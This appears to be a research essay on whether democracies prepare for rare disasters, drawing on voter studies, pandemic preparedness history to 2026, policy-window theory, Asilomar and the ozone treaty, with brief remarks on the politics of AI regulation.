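Most voters prefer prevention to relief, but legislators who favour relief may still be right about what wins elections. If only relief cheques win votes, as Healy and Malhotra's results suggest, a legislator who wants to keep the job has good reason to give relief more weight. Publicity can make officials more willing to fund prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that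 needed a substantial tax increase.

### Does living through a disaster change people's minds?

If only experience persuades people, those who have been through a disaster should support public prevention more than those who have not. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested this in a survey of 2,618 Americans. They asked respondents to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

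Bechtel and Mannino interpreted that figure as opposition to preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues interpreted it as support because federal spending from 1985 to 2010 favoured relief far more heavily, by about thirty to one. The figure is weak evidence for either view, because people with no opinion may split the money in half.

The comparison between people is more informative. Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents whether a disaster had affected their household in the past ten years, with effects ranging from closed roads to injury or financial loss. Because people may misremember or exaggerate, they also matched respondents' home counties to records of disaster damage and injuries.

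Neither personal experience of disasters nor economic damage in a respondent's county predicted support for preparedness. The third of respondents whom disasters had affected most gave preparedness 0.6 percentage points more of the budget than the third affected least. The difference between the counties with the most and the least economic damage was 0.2 points. Both estimates have a margin of error of about two points, so a large effect is unlikely. People who expected a disaster in their own county didn't give preparedness a larger share either, but people who described themselves as patient gave it about two points more.

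The rise in flood insurance after floods doesn't necessarily contradict this, because insurance pays for the buyer's own house, while the survey asked how to spend public money. People can learn from a flood that their street is at risk without learning whether a dam would save more than relief costs. Bechtel and Mannino also asked about the past ten years, so a burst of support that lasted only a year or two would be hard to detect.

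Bechtel and Mannino suspected that people lacked information about what prevention achieves, so they ran an experiment. Everyone read that disasters had caused more than $1 trillion of damage since the 1980s. A randomly chosen third also read that experts thought better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated an average of $49.7 million to preparedness, compared with $44.4 million among those who read only the introduction. Another third read about the relief that the government can provide, and their answers barely differed from those of the introduction-only group.

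The message about Katrina had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats, and on people with and without experience of disasters. It had more effect on people who cared less about the environment, perhaps because environmentalists already believed in prevention. Reading three sentences about benefits therefore had more effect than living for years in a damaged county. But people answered right after reading the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

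Cost had little effect on support. Bechtel and Mannino also asked people how they would vote on a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and varied its price at random. Average support was about 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. People who respond so weakly to a sevenfold difference in price are probably expressing a general liking for dams or prevention rather than weighing this dam's costs and benefits.

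These results count against the belief that people must suffer a disaster before they will support public spending to prevent one. That is encouraging for anyone who wants precaution against an unprecedented hazard, but only to a point, because Bechtel and Mannino compared direct experience with second-hand experience, and nobody has either kind of experience with a hazard that has never happened. Americans who have never been in a disaster have still watched disasters on television, and the message that worked was about one of the most famous disasters.

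### Why popular prevention may win few votes

Voters will reward a president for a levee only if they know about it, connect it with the president and care about it enough to change their vote. Suppose 70 out of 100 voters favour more flood protection, 10 of those 70 know that the government paid for a new levee, and one of those 10 switches to the president's party because of it. A poll would show 70% support for flood protection, but the president's party would gain only one vote in a hundred.

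Not knowing about prevention spending may keep voters from supporting it. Before the 2000 election, federal preparedness spending came to about 50 cents per person a year, and most of it went to projects that paid nothing directly to individuals. One programme, Project Impact, was easier to notice. Through it, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each in the late 1990s and worked directly with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways that affected the vote.

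They also found that large projects won no more votes than small ones, which is evidence against the idea that voters just don't notice prevention. But the study had no data on news coverage, and most voters may not hear about even a large project.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward preparedness spending even on projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which made up about 45% of the total. The party in power didn't gain from preparedness spending in the previous term either. So voters don't seem to be giving the credit to a successor when a levee begun under one president opens under the next. But finishing a levee doesn't show voters that it works, because decades may pass before a severe flood. If the levee holds, residents will remember an ordinary storm because they never saw the flood it prevented.

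Voters' short memories cannot explain why they respond differently to relief and preparedness spending, since relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. But this comparison doesn't measure how much voters value protection from future floods. Patient people's greater support for preparedness suggests that impatience plays some part.

Low salience fits most of the evidence, although none of these studies measures it directly. In 2006, a year after Katrina, Californians voted on borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had been warning about the state's levees for some time, and the campaign's ballot statement invoked Katrina. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 56% in fairly conservative Orange County, where little of the money would be spent. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and pumps among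 their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller than these figures suggest, but it must still have been very large.

German voters responded similarly to the floods of July 2021. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, a paper in The Journal of Politics, found that national support for the Green Party rose immediately after the floods but fell back within weeks, while incumbents who promised money for rebuilding gained votes. A vote for the Greens is only a rough measure of demand for prevention, since it is also a vote for the rest of their programme.

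Voters may also judge a government's preparation more closely after it fails. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Arceneaux and Stein of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had a view on whether government policy had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were linked to opposition to the mayor. If voters punish failed prevention more readily than they reward successful prevention, politicians have some reason to prepare, but that reason is weak when the disaster will probably come after they leave office.

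### What remains in dispute

Researchers still disagree about whether voters are responsible for the lack of prevention. Healy and Malhotra blame voters, while Gilens and colleagues blame institutions. They suggest that officials misjudge public opinion, that the news media cover damage more than preparation, and that disaster victims lobby harder for relief than the general public does for prevention. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a blog post about their research, adds that the field has no generally recognised experts. Mendelberg replied that emergency management is an established profession with about 12,000 directors, mostly in local and state government. These directors may know what to do but not be well known enough to influence voters.

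Publicity may also not be enough to turn support into votes. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* compared changes in election results after a climate adaptation policy and found no overall effect on support for incumbents. Their support rose modestly where earlier disruption to insurance had been limited, but not where it had been chronic. People in the worst-affected places may have noticed the policy but thought it too small or too temporary. None of these studies tested the effect of publicity directly by publicising prevention spending in randomly chosen districts and comparing votes there with votes elsewhere.

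All of this research concerns familiar hazards, mainly storms, floods and epidemics, and most of it concerns public spending. Precaution against AI would depend more on regulation, which the industry has reason to resist. Public support that is broad but rarely decides how people vote might therefore do less to secure AI regulation than to get a dam built.

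## What have pandemics shown about preparing in advance?

Pandemics are the closest available test of whether democracies can prepare for a rare global catastrophe. Experts had warned of one for decades before COVID-19, and few voters remembered an earlier pandemic that had disrupted their lives. But planners could study the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, whereas an AI catastrophe has no precedent. The 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 546,000 Americans and the other two killed far fewer, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

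### The 1976 vaccination campaign

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, and killed one or two. Scientists thought it had descended from the 1918 virus and survived in pigs, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then director of the federal institute for infectious diseases. Some also thought a pandemic was nearly due. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that February that pandemics came every 11 years. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics were 11 years apart, but the 1918 and 1957 pandemics were 39 years apart, and the next one after 1968 did not come until 2009.

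In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country by December, and Congress provided $135 million. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, whom the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked to find out what had gone wrong. It describes how disputes over children's doses and legal liability delayed the first injections until October. On 16 December officials suspended the campaign because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic never came.

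The decision to prepare for swine flu in 1976 was easier to defend than the result suggests. The US population was about twice as large as in 1918, so a virus as deadly as the one that year would have killed more than a million Americans. Even a 1% chance of that meant more than 10,000 expected deaths, though antibiotics would have saved some patients. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated. If everyone had taken it, there would have been about 2,000 cases, most of them not fatal.

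Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize how officials made the decision. Experts were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and they committed the government to "deciding more than had to be decided". In March officials chose both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. They could have made it, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Waiting was risky too, because influenza can cross a country in weeks and vaccinating everyone takes months. But the plan did not require officials to reconsider when summer came with no outbreak beyond Fort Dix. *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, discusses the one major recommendation that Congress's auditors made in 1977, which was that officials who act on very limited evidence should set dates in advance for re-examining the decision.

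In January 1977 a different strain of influenza broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. With an outbreak now under way, Califano released the combined vaccine for people at high risk, even though the side effect was as dangerous as before.

The false alarm seems to have affected officials more than the public. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on general opinion was small, though they had no good data. But people in Washington remembered the campaign as a "fiasco", and the officials involved were still visibly upset when they talked about it more than a year later. A government can therefore become more reluctant to act even if most voters have forgiven or forgotten the mistake. The campaign also left the country with better disease surveillance and brought influenza into federal vaccination programmes.

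### The 2005 influenza plan

In 2005 the United States again prepared for an influenza pandemic that did not come. H5N1 bird flu had spread through poultry in Asia and killed about 60 people, roughly half of those known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between humans. In June, Senators Barack Obama, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, warned of a pandemic in a New York Times article. In November President George W. Bush announced a national strategy and asked for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $6 billion over the following year. The money paid for antiviral drugs, vaccine factories and a stockpile of H5N1 vaccine. Stockpiling allowed officials to make the vaccine without also deciding to give it to people, two decisions that had been made together in 1976.

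This is one of the better examples of precaution before a disaster, but the government was also reacting to other disasters. Hurricane Katrina had struck two months before Bush's announcement. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), an account by the federal preparedness agency ASPR, traces the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to Katrina, which had both exposed gaps in the country's emergency response. Politicians who had just seen one kind of emergency overwhelm the government were apparently more willing to prepare for another. There is little sign that voters demanded the plan.

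Funding then declined. Federal grants to states for health emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to about $660 million by the mid-2010s, and money for hospital preparedness fell by half, according to Homeland Security Today. During the mild pandemic of 2009, the government gave out about 85 million respirator masks from the national stockpile and never fully replaced them. The preparations were also narrow, since H5N1 vaccine and influenza drugs were useless against a coronavirus.

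### What SARS and MERS changed

Some places had more relevant experience. SARS, a coronavirus, killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and MERS, a related virus, killed 38 in South Korea in 2015. Both governments changed their laws soon after these outbreaks.

Taiwan built a national command centre in 2004 and amended its disease-control law to let one body direct ministries, hospitals and local governments in an epidemic. The law also required stockpiles of protective equipment. On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms, and the command structure was running three weeks later.

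South Korea's government angered the public in 2015 by refusing at first to name the hospitals where MERS was spreading. The legislature then required officials to publish where patients had been and let them use phone-location and bank-card records to trace contacts. Regulators also gained a way to approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. In the United States, the official test was faulty, and regulators did not let most laboratories use their own until the end of February.

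The results in 2020 look like strong evidence for learning from a smaller disaster, until one adds other countries.

| Place | Earlier outbreak of SARS or MERS | Confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | Under 1 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | About 18 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | About 410 |
| New Zealand | No significant outbreak | About 5 |
| Japan | No significant outbreak | About 27 |
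| United Kingdom | No significant outbreak | Over 1,000 |
| United States | No significant outbreak | Over 1,000 |

New Zealand and Japan did well against Covid-19 without having had an earlier outbreak. Canada did much worse than either, although SARS had killed 44 people there and prompted the government to found a national public health agency. In 2019 Canadian officials threw away about two million expired masks from the emergency stockpile without replacing them.

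Geography and custom also differ. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all three could control arrivals more easily. Many people in East Asia already wore masks when ill. Taiwan's government distrusted Beijing's early reassurances for political as well as medical reasons. With so few places to compare, nobody can separate these influences reliably.

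Still, what happened in Taiwan and South Korea is hard to explain without the earlier outbreaks, because officials used powers that lawmakers had created in response to them. In Taiwan, those powers were still in place more than 15 years after the outbreak. They worked best against the kind of emergency that had inspired them. Taiwan was slow to obtain vaccines, and nearly all of the roughly 15,000 COVID-19 deaths it recorded by the end of 2022 came after its successful first year.

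### Whether COVID-19 changed people's minds

If experience creates demand for preparation, the worst pandemic in a century should have created a lot of it. Researchers could test this unusually well with a British election survey that questions the same people repeatedly. They compared 8,025 people's answers from before the pandemic, between May 2018 and December 2019, with their answers from June 2020. Respondents placed themselves on an 11-point scale from cutting taxes and spending much less on health and social services to raising taxes and spending much more.

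Everyone lived through the pandemic, so the researchers used people's jobs to measure how much danger each faced. Dentists and nurses work close to others, and farmers don't. Occupations near the top of this closeness scale had a COVID-19 death rate about a third higher than those near the bottom. In simplified form, the effect of the danger was:

effect = (change in support among people in close-contact jobs) − (change in support among people in other jobs)

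People in jobs with a higher risk of infection did not become more willing to pay for a bigger health service. The estimated effect was about zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even a small one. Support did not rise noticeably in the population as a whole either. People in riskier jobs had noticed the danger and wanted protection from the current emergency, since they worried more about catching the virus and were more willing to accept restrictions.

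People answered in June 2020, early in the pandemic, when they may have thought the emergency would soon pass. The question also concerned taxes, social services and ordinary health care, so someone could have wanted more vaccine research and still given the same answer as before. The study therefore doesn't show that COVID-19 left support for pandemic preparedness unchanged, but it is consistent with the American finding that people affected by disasters were no more supportive of public preparedness than others.

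American polls show large majorities for preparing, but organisations that wanted the spending commissioned many of them. In 2021, 71% of voters approved of President Joe Biden's proposal to spend $30 billion on preparedness, according to Data for Progress (2021), a progressive polling group working with the campaign group Guarding Against Pandemics. Bankman-Fried and Winter, in *Support For Investing in Pandemic Preparedness is Resilient to Partisan Arguments*, report that support also held up when people read arguments on both sides. Gabriel Bankman-Fried had founded Guarding Against Pandemics.

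Poll results depended heavily on what people were asked. In a 2023 poll for BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, 95% wanted the federal government to prepare for health emergencies. But in an industry-commissioned poll described in Bio.News' *Americans want better pandemic preparedness*, only half thought the government was spending too little. People may also assume that somebody is dealing with the problem. A 2023 survey for the Pandemic Action Network, an advocacy group, found that Americans expected the government to be better prepared next time, even as Congress was declining to pay for it (*National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness*, 2023).

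Independent polls also show support for preparing, but fewer signs of urgency. In April 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2025) found that both Republicans and Democrats wanted protection against pandemics to be a priority. The health research organisation KFF (2026) asked in June 2026, during the third-largest Ebola outbreak on record, whether the government was doing enough to keep Ebola out of the country. The largest group, 39%, were not sure.

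KFF also found that 40% of adults thought the government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, up from 26% in January 2025. Almost all of the change came from Democrats and independents. The share of Democrats who thought it was less prepared rose from 27% to 67%, while the share of Republicans who thought the country was more prepared rose from 44% to 56%. Preparedness had changed in those 18 months, but many people were very likely judging the president, since Democrats and Republicans drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

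### What happened to the $30 billion

Congress began cutting Biden's proposal before the pandemic had ended. In the summer of 2021, after more than 600,000 American deaths, Democrats were considering as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. In September the White House lowered its request to $15 billion as a first instalment of a $65 billion plan. By the autumn the bill contained about $10 billion, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. Of that, $7 billion was for general public health work such as hiring staff and replacing old computers, and only $3 billion was for laboratories, vaccines and treatments.

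Then the whole $1.75 trillion bill failed. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, refused to support it, citing inflation and the pandemic, according to Goodkind (2021) in Fortune.

The money was part of a bill that failed over its total cost, so its failure does not show that Congress opposed preparedness. But when Democrats had to choose between priorities, few insisted on preparedness. Representative Ritchie Torres, who wanted the full amount, told The Hill that it had less organised advocacy behind it than issues like climate change. Much of the advocacy it did have was fragile. Guarding Against Pandemics relied heavily on money from its founder's brother, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

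Later funding requests fared little better. In December 2022 Congress did not provide the roughly $10 billion that the White House wanted for COVID-19, some of it for next-generation vaccines, according to Axios' *The health care policies that didn't make the cut* (2022). Republicans argued that earlier relief laws had provided plenty. The 2023 debt-ceiling deal took back nearly $28 billion in unspent pandemic money, according to ASA's *COVID-19 Rescissions* (2023). The 2024 spending law took back another $4.3 billion, but gave $65 million more to the agency that develops emergency vaccines and treatments and $15 million more to the national stockpile. Axios (2024) observed that most of the country had moved on from pandemics.

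Congress did pass one substantial reform, a package that two senators from opposite parties had negotiated. The package was part of the December 2022 spending law. It created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and cost far less than Biden's plan.

### American law and budgets up to 2026

The 2006 preparedness law needs periodic renewal. Congress renewed it in 2013 and again in June 2019, six months before COVID-19 appeared, when hardly any voters were thinking about pandemics. Its main provisions expired in 2023, just after the worst pandemic in living memory. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, explains that Congress included a renewal in a large spending package in December 2024 but removed it, along with much else, after President-elect Donald Trump's team objected to the package's size. Temporary measures have kept many of the law's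 programmes running.

On 24 November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill. "We can't keep waiting for the next crisis to get ready," Trahan said in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

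Budgets followed a different course from the law. The core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, stayed at roughly $6.5–8 billion from 2011 to 2021. It then rose by 9.0% in 2022 and 11.2% in 2023, and has been flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Together, those increases come to about 21%, but consumer prices have risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so the agency can buy little more than it could then.

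The main grant for state and local preparedness was $735 million in both 2025 and 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). After adjusting for inflation, that is less than half the 2002 grant of $940 million.

The Trump administration proposed abolishing the CDC's preparedness programme, arguing that states could do the work better. CT Mirror (2026) lists this proposal among $33 billion of proposed health cuts, most of which Congress rejected. Yet the CDC lost about 28% of its staff between late 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The administration had also cancelled 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent. Trust for America's Health campaigns for larger public health budgets, but the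 staffing figures support its point that a stable budget can hide a loss of capacity.

Spending on preparedness also does not show whether anyone is ready. In February 2026 Congress's auditors found that the two main preparedness grant programmes, which cost nearly $900 million a year, did not adequately track whether states could respond to an emergency, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026). International rankings before COVID-19 also failed to show readiness. A well-known 2019 index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and the United Kingdom second.

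### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments agreed in late 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the World Health Organization (WHO) assembly adopted the legally binding text on 20 May 2025. But countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing viruses and vaccines. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries remember sharing data during COVID-19 and then waiting for vaccines, while richer ones want to protect their drug companies.

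Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. On 13 November they reaffirmed a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. The same month, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The United States has left the WHO and is not taking part.

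After SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people, governments agreed on stronger international health rules within two years. They had been revising the old rules since 1995 and had a draft to work from. Agreement came no faster after COVID-19, a far larger disaster. Those negotiators started almost from nothing, on a subject where rich and poor countries had opposing interests.

### How far "panic and neglect" fits

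Public health experts often describe this history as a cycle of panic and neglect. One-off emergency money for the CDC fits the phrase well. The Congressional Research Service gives these amounts:

| Emergency | One-off money for the CDC |
|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $2.0 billion |
| Ebola, 2014–15 | $1.8 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $0.4 billion |
| COVID-19, to April 2024 | $25.2 billion |

Emergency funding arrives after an outbreak has begun and cannot support permanent staff. The White House asked for Zika funds in February 2016, and Congress approved them in late September, after the summer mosquito season.

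Other parts of the record fit the cycle of panic and neglect less well. Officials made the 2005 plan, and Congress renewed the preparedness law twice, when no pandemic was under way. The CDC's regular budget hardly changed between emergencies. Neglect set in before the COVID-19 emergency was over, so fading memory cannot be the whole explanation. In 2021 preparedness competed with child care, climate spending and the cost of the pandemic itself, and many people were tired of the subject.

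The most durable gains were organisations and legal powers that did not depend on a new burst of public interest. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress set up under the 2006 law, pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. Fourteen years later it was ready to fund COVID-19 vaccines, and it has advanced at least 127 products against the disease, according to Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026), an advocacy group. Between pandemics, BARDA worked on threats such as anthrax and drug-resistant bacteria. Companies also had a reason to defend its budget, while the masks given out in 2009 had no similar backing.

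Even BARDA's work falls far short of what officials think is necessary. A federal report in 2026 estimated that developing and preparing vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies would need another $66.9 billion by 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026). That is slightly more than the $65 billion plan the White House announced five years earlier.

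## Have governments acted against a danger before it struck?

Governments have sometimes acted against a danger before it did mass harm. Political scientists who study how problems get official attention would expect this to be rare, because attention usually follows a crisis. Governments restricted genetic engineering in the 1970s and the gases that destroy ozone in the 1980s. In the 1990s they paid to search for dangerous asteroids and pushed companies to fix date errors in computers before the year 2000. In most of these cases, scientists, officials or firms pressed for action and the public mostly went along.

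### Policy windows

Officials can deal with only a few problems at a time. The political scientist John Kingdon explained which ones they take up by describing three "streams" of activity that usually run separately:

- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, because of a crisis, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, whether or not anyone has asked for them.
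- The politics stream contains elections, lobbying and the public mood.

A policy window is the short period in which the three come together and a law can pass. An engineer may spend ten years refining a plan for a dam that no politician wants. If a flood then alarms the public just as a sympathetic government takes office, the plan has a chance. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and push it at such moments. If no proposal is ready, the window usually closes before anyone can produce one, because public attention may last for weeks and a workable plan can take years.

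*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979* (Kingdon, 2011) draws mainly on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists, journalists and academics in Washington, along with 23 case studies of health and transport policy. Kingdon held the interviews over four summers and spoke to many of the same people each year, so he could watch issues rise and fall instead of relying on memories of the ones that succeeded. But he did not choose the people at random, and the interviews covered two fields in one national government.

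Kingdon studied how issues reach the agenda, not how Congress decides them. Later researchers therefore divided the process into two windows, according to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026). In the first, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the second, supporters need enough votes, and anyone with a veto can stop them. President Biden's $30 billion proposal for pandemic preparedness got through the first window but failed at the second.

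Public attention can help open the first window, but it may do so for only part of a problem. Signé cites research by Schiff on social media and Congress, which found that legislators' attention to AI followed the public's when people discussed its economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics.

### Focusing events

Kingdon thought that problems often need a crisis to push them onto the agenda, and that a disaster can "bowl over everything standing in the way." The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test by defining a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

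The last condition explains much of how this works. Officials and industries can usually manage bad news by releasing it slowly or describing it in their own terms, but not when everyone sees a burning refinery on the same evening. Groups that have long been shut out of decisions then get a hearing, and defenders of the existing policy have to explain why it failed.

Birkland calls disasters "potential focusing events" because nobody can know beforehand whether one will lead to policy change. In *After Disaster*, he compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that many brought news coverage but no serious effort to change policy. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom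 lead to new law. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that on such divisive subjects each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, so more attention produces more argument.

An event is more likely to change policy if its cause is clear, the harm is severe and organised groups are ready to use the moment. Repetition also helps. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan in which opportunities for policy change tended to follow an accumulation of similar events rather than a single one.

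A new law may also do nothing to prevent the next disaster. Between March and August 2020 Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, including one worth $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues examined all eleven and found that they funded relief, testing and care, and made the rules of existing programmes more flexible. None of the laws reformed existing policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis.

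On this theory, a hazard that has never struck is unlikely to reach the agenda. Under the definition, though, an event only has to reveal that harm is possible, which a discovery or a near miss could do without killing anyone.

### Genetic engineering

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might escape from the laboratory and carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg put off the experiment. Within two years other scientists had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that researchers began calling Berg to request his materials for alarming experiments, and that when he asked about the risks, they had not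 considered them.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The moratorium had no legal force but was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift it.

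They knew very little about the danger. Nobody had fallen ill. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, acknowledged that scientists hardly knew how long laboratory bacteria survived outside, or whether added DNA would help or hinder them. The participants agreed that most research should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier work:

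| Level of risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

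They also agreed that some experiments should wait, including work with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. It could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them.

The public became involved afterwards. When Harvard University applied to build a special laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing and imposed a three-month moratorium. A board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to control the research, none of which passed.

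The scientists had reasons to agree even though no disaster had occurred. Many remembered what the atomic bomb had done to the reputation of physics. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers told them that they could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience". They also expected the government to regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. Their caution delayed some promising experiments by about seven months, required spending on safer laboratories, and led to years of political argument that Berg called "nightmarish".

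Within a few years, experience showed that the engineered bacteria posed little risk, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, judges that, apart from improving general laboratory safety, most of the precautions were useful only if the risk was real. People who see Asilomar as an overreaction can cite this. But the participants had said at the outset that the rules should start strict and change with the evidence, so the mistake did fairly little harm and was easy to correct. The officials who planned the swine flu campaign a year later made no provision for such changes.

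Because scientists acted before the public was involved, they also chose which dangers to consider. Grace notes that the organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The law professor Alex Capron told the meeting that weighing the risks against the benefits was "a social decision". According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argued in *Science* that year that Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world.

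### The ozone layer

In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart in the strong sunlight and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the cycle of reactions leaves it unchanged. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

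The American public responded faster than one would expect from the theory of focusing events. Many people stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Substitutes such as pumps and roll-on deodorants were cheap and already in the shops. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and industry, and for about a decade chemical companies successfully opposed wider limits.

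In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. The models had not predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

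Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on incomplete evidence. Scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica and the build-up of CFCs in the air, and had shown in the laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone. They had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, which unusual winds or the solar cycle might have explained. They had no agreed evidence of ozone loss over populated countries, and nobody could identify any extra case of skin cancer. Research aircraft were measuring chlorine over Antarctica in the final weeks of negotiation, but scientists announced the first results two weeks after the signing. Negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations and relied on the older theory that CFCs deplete ozone.

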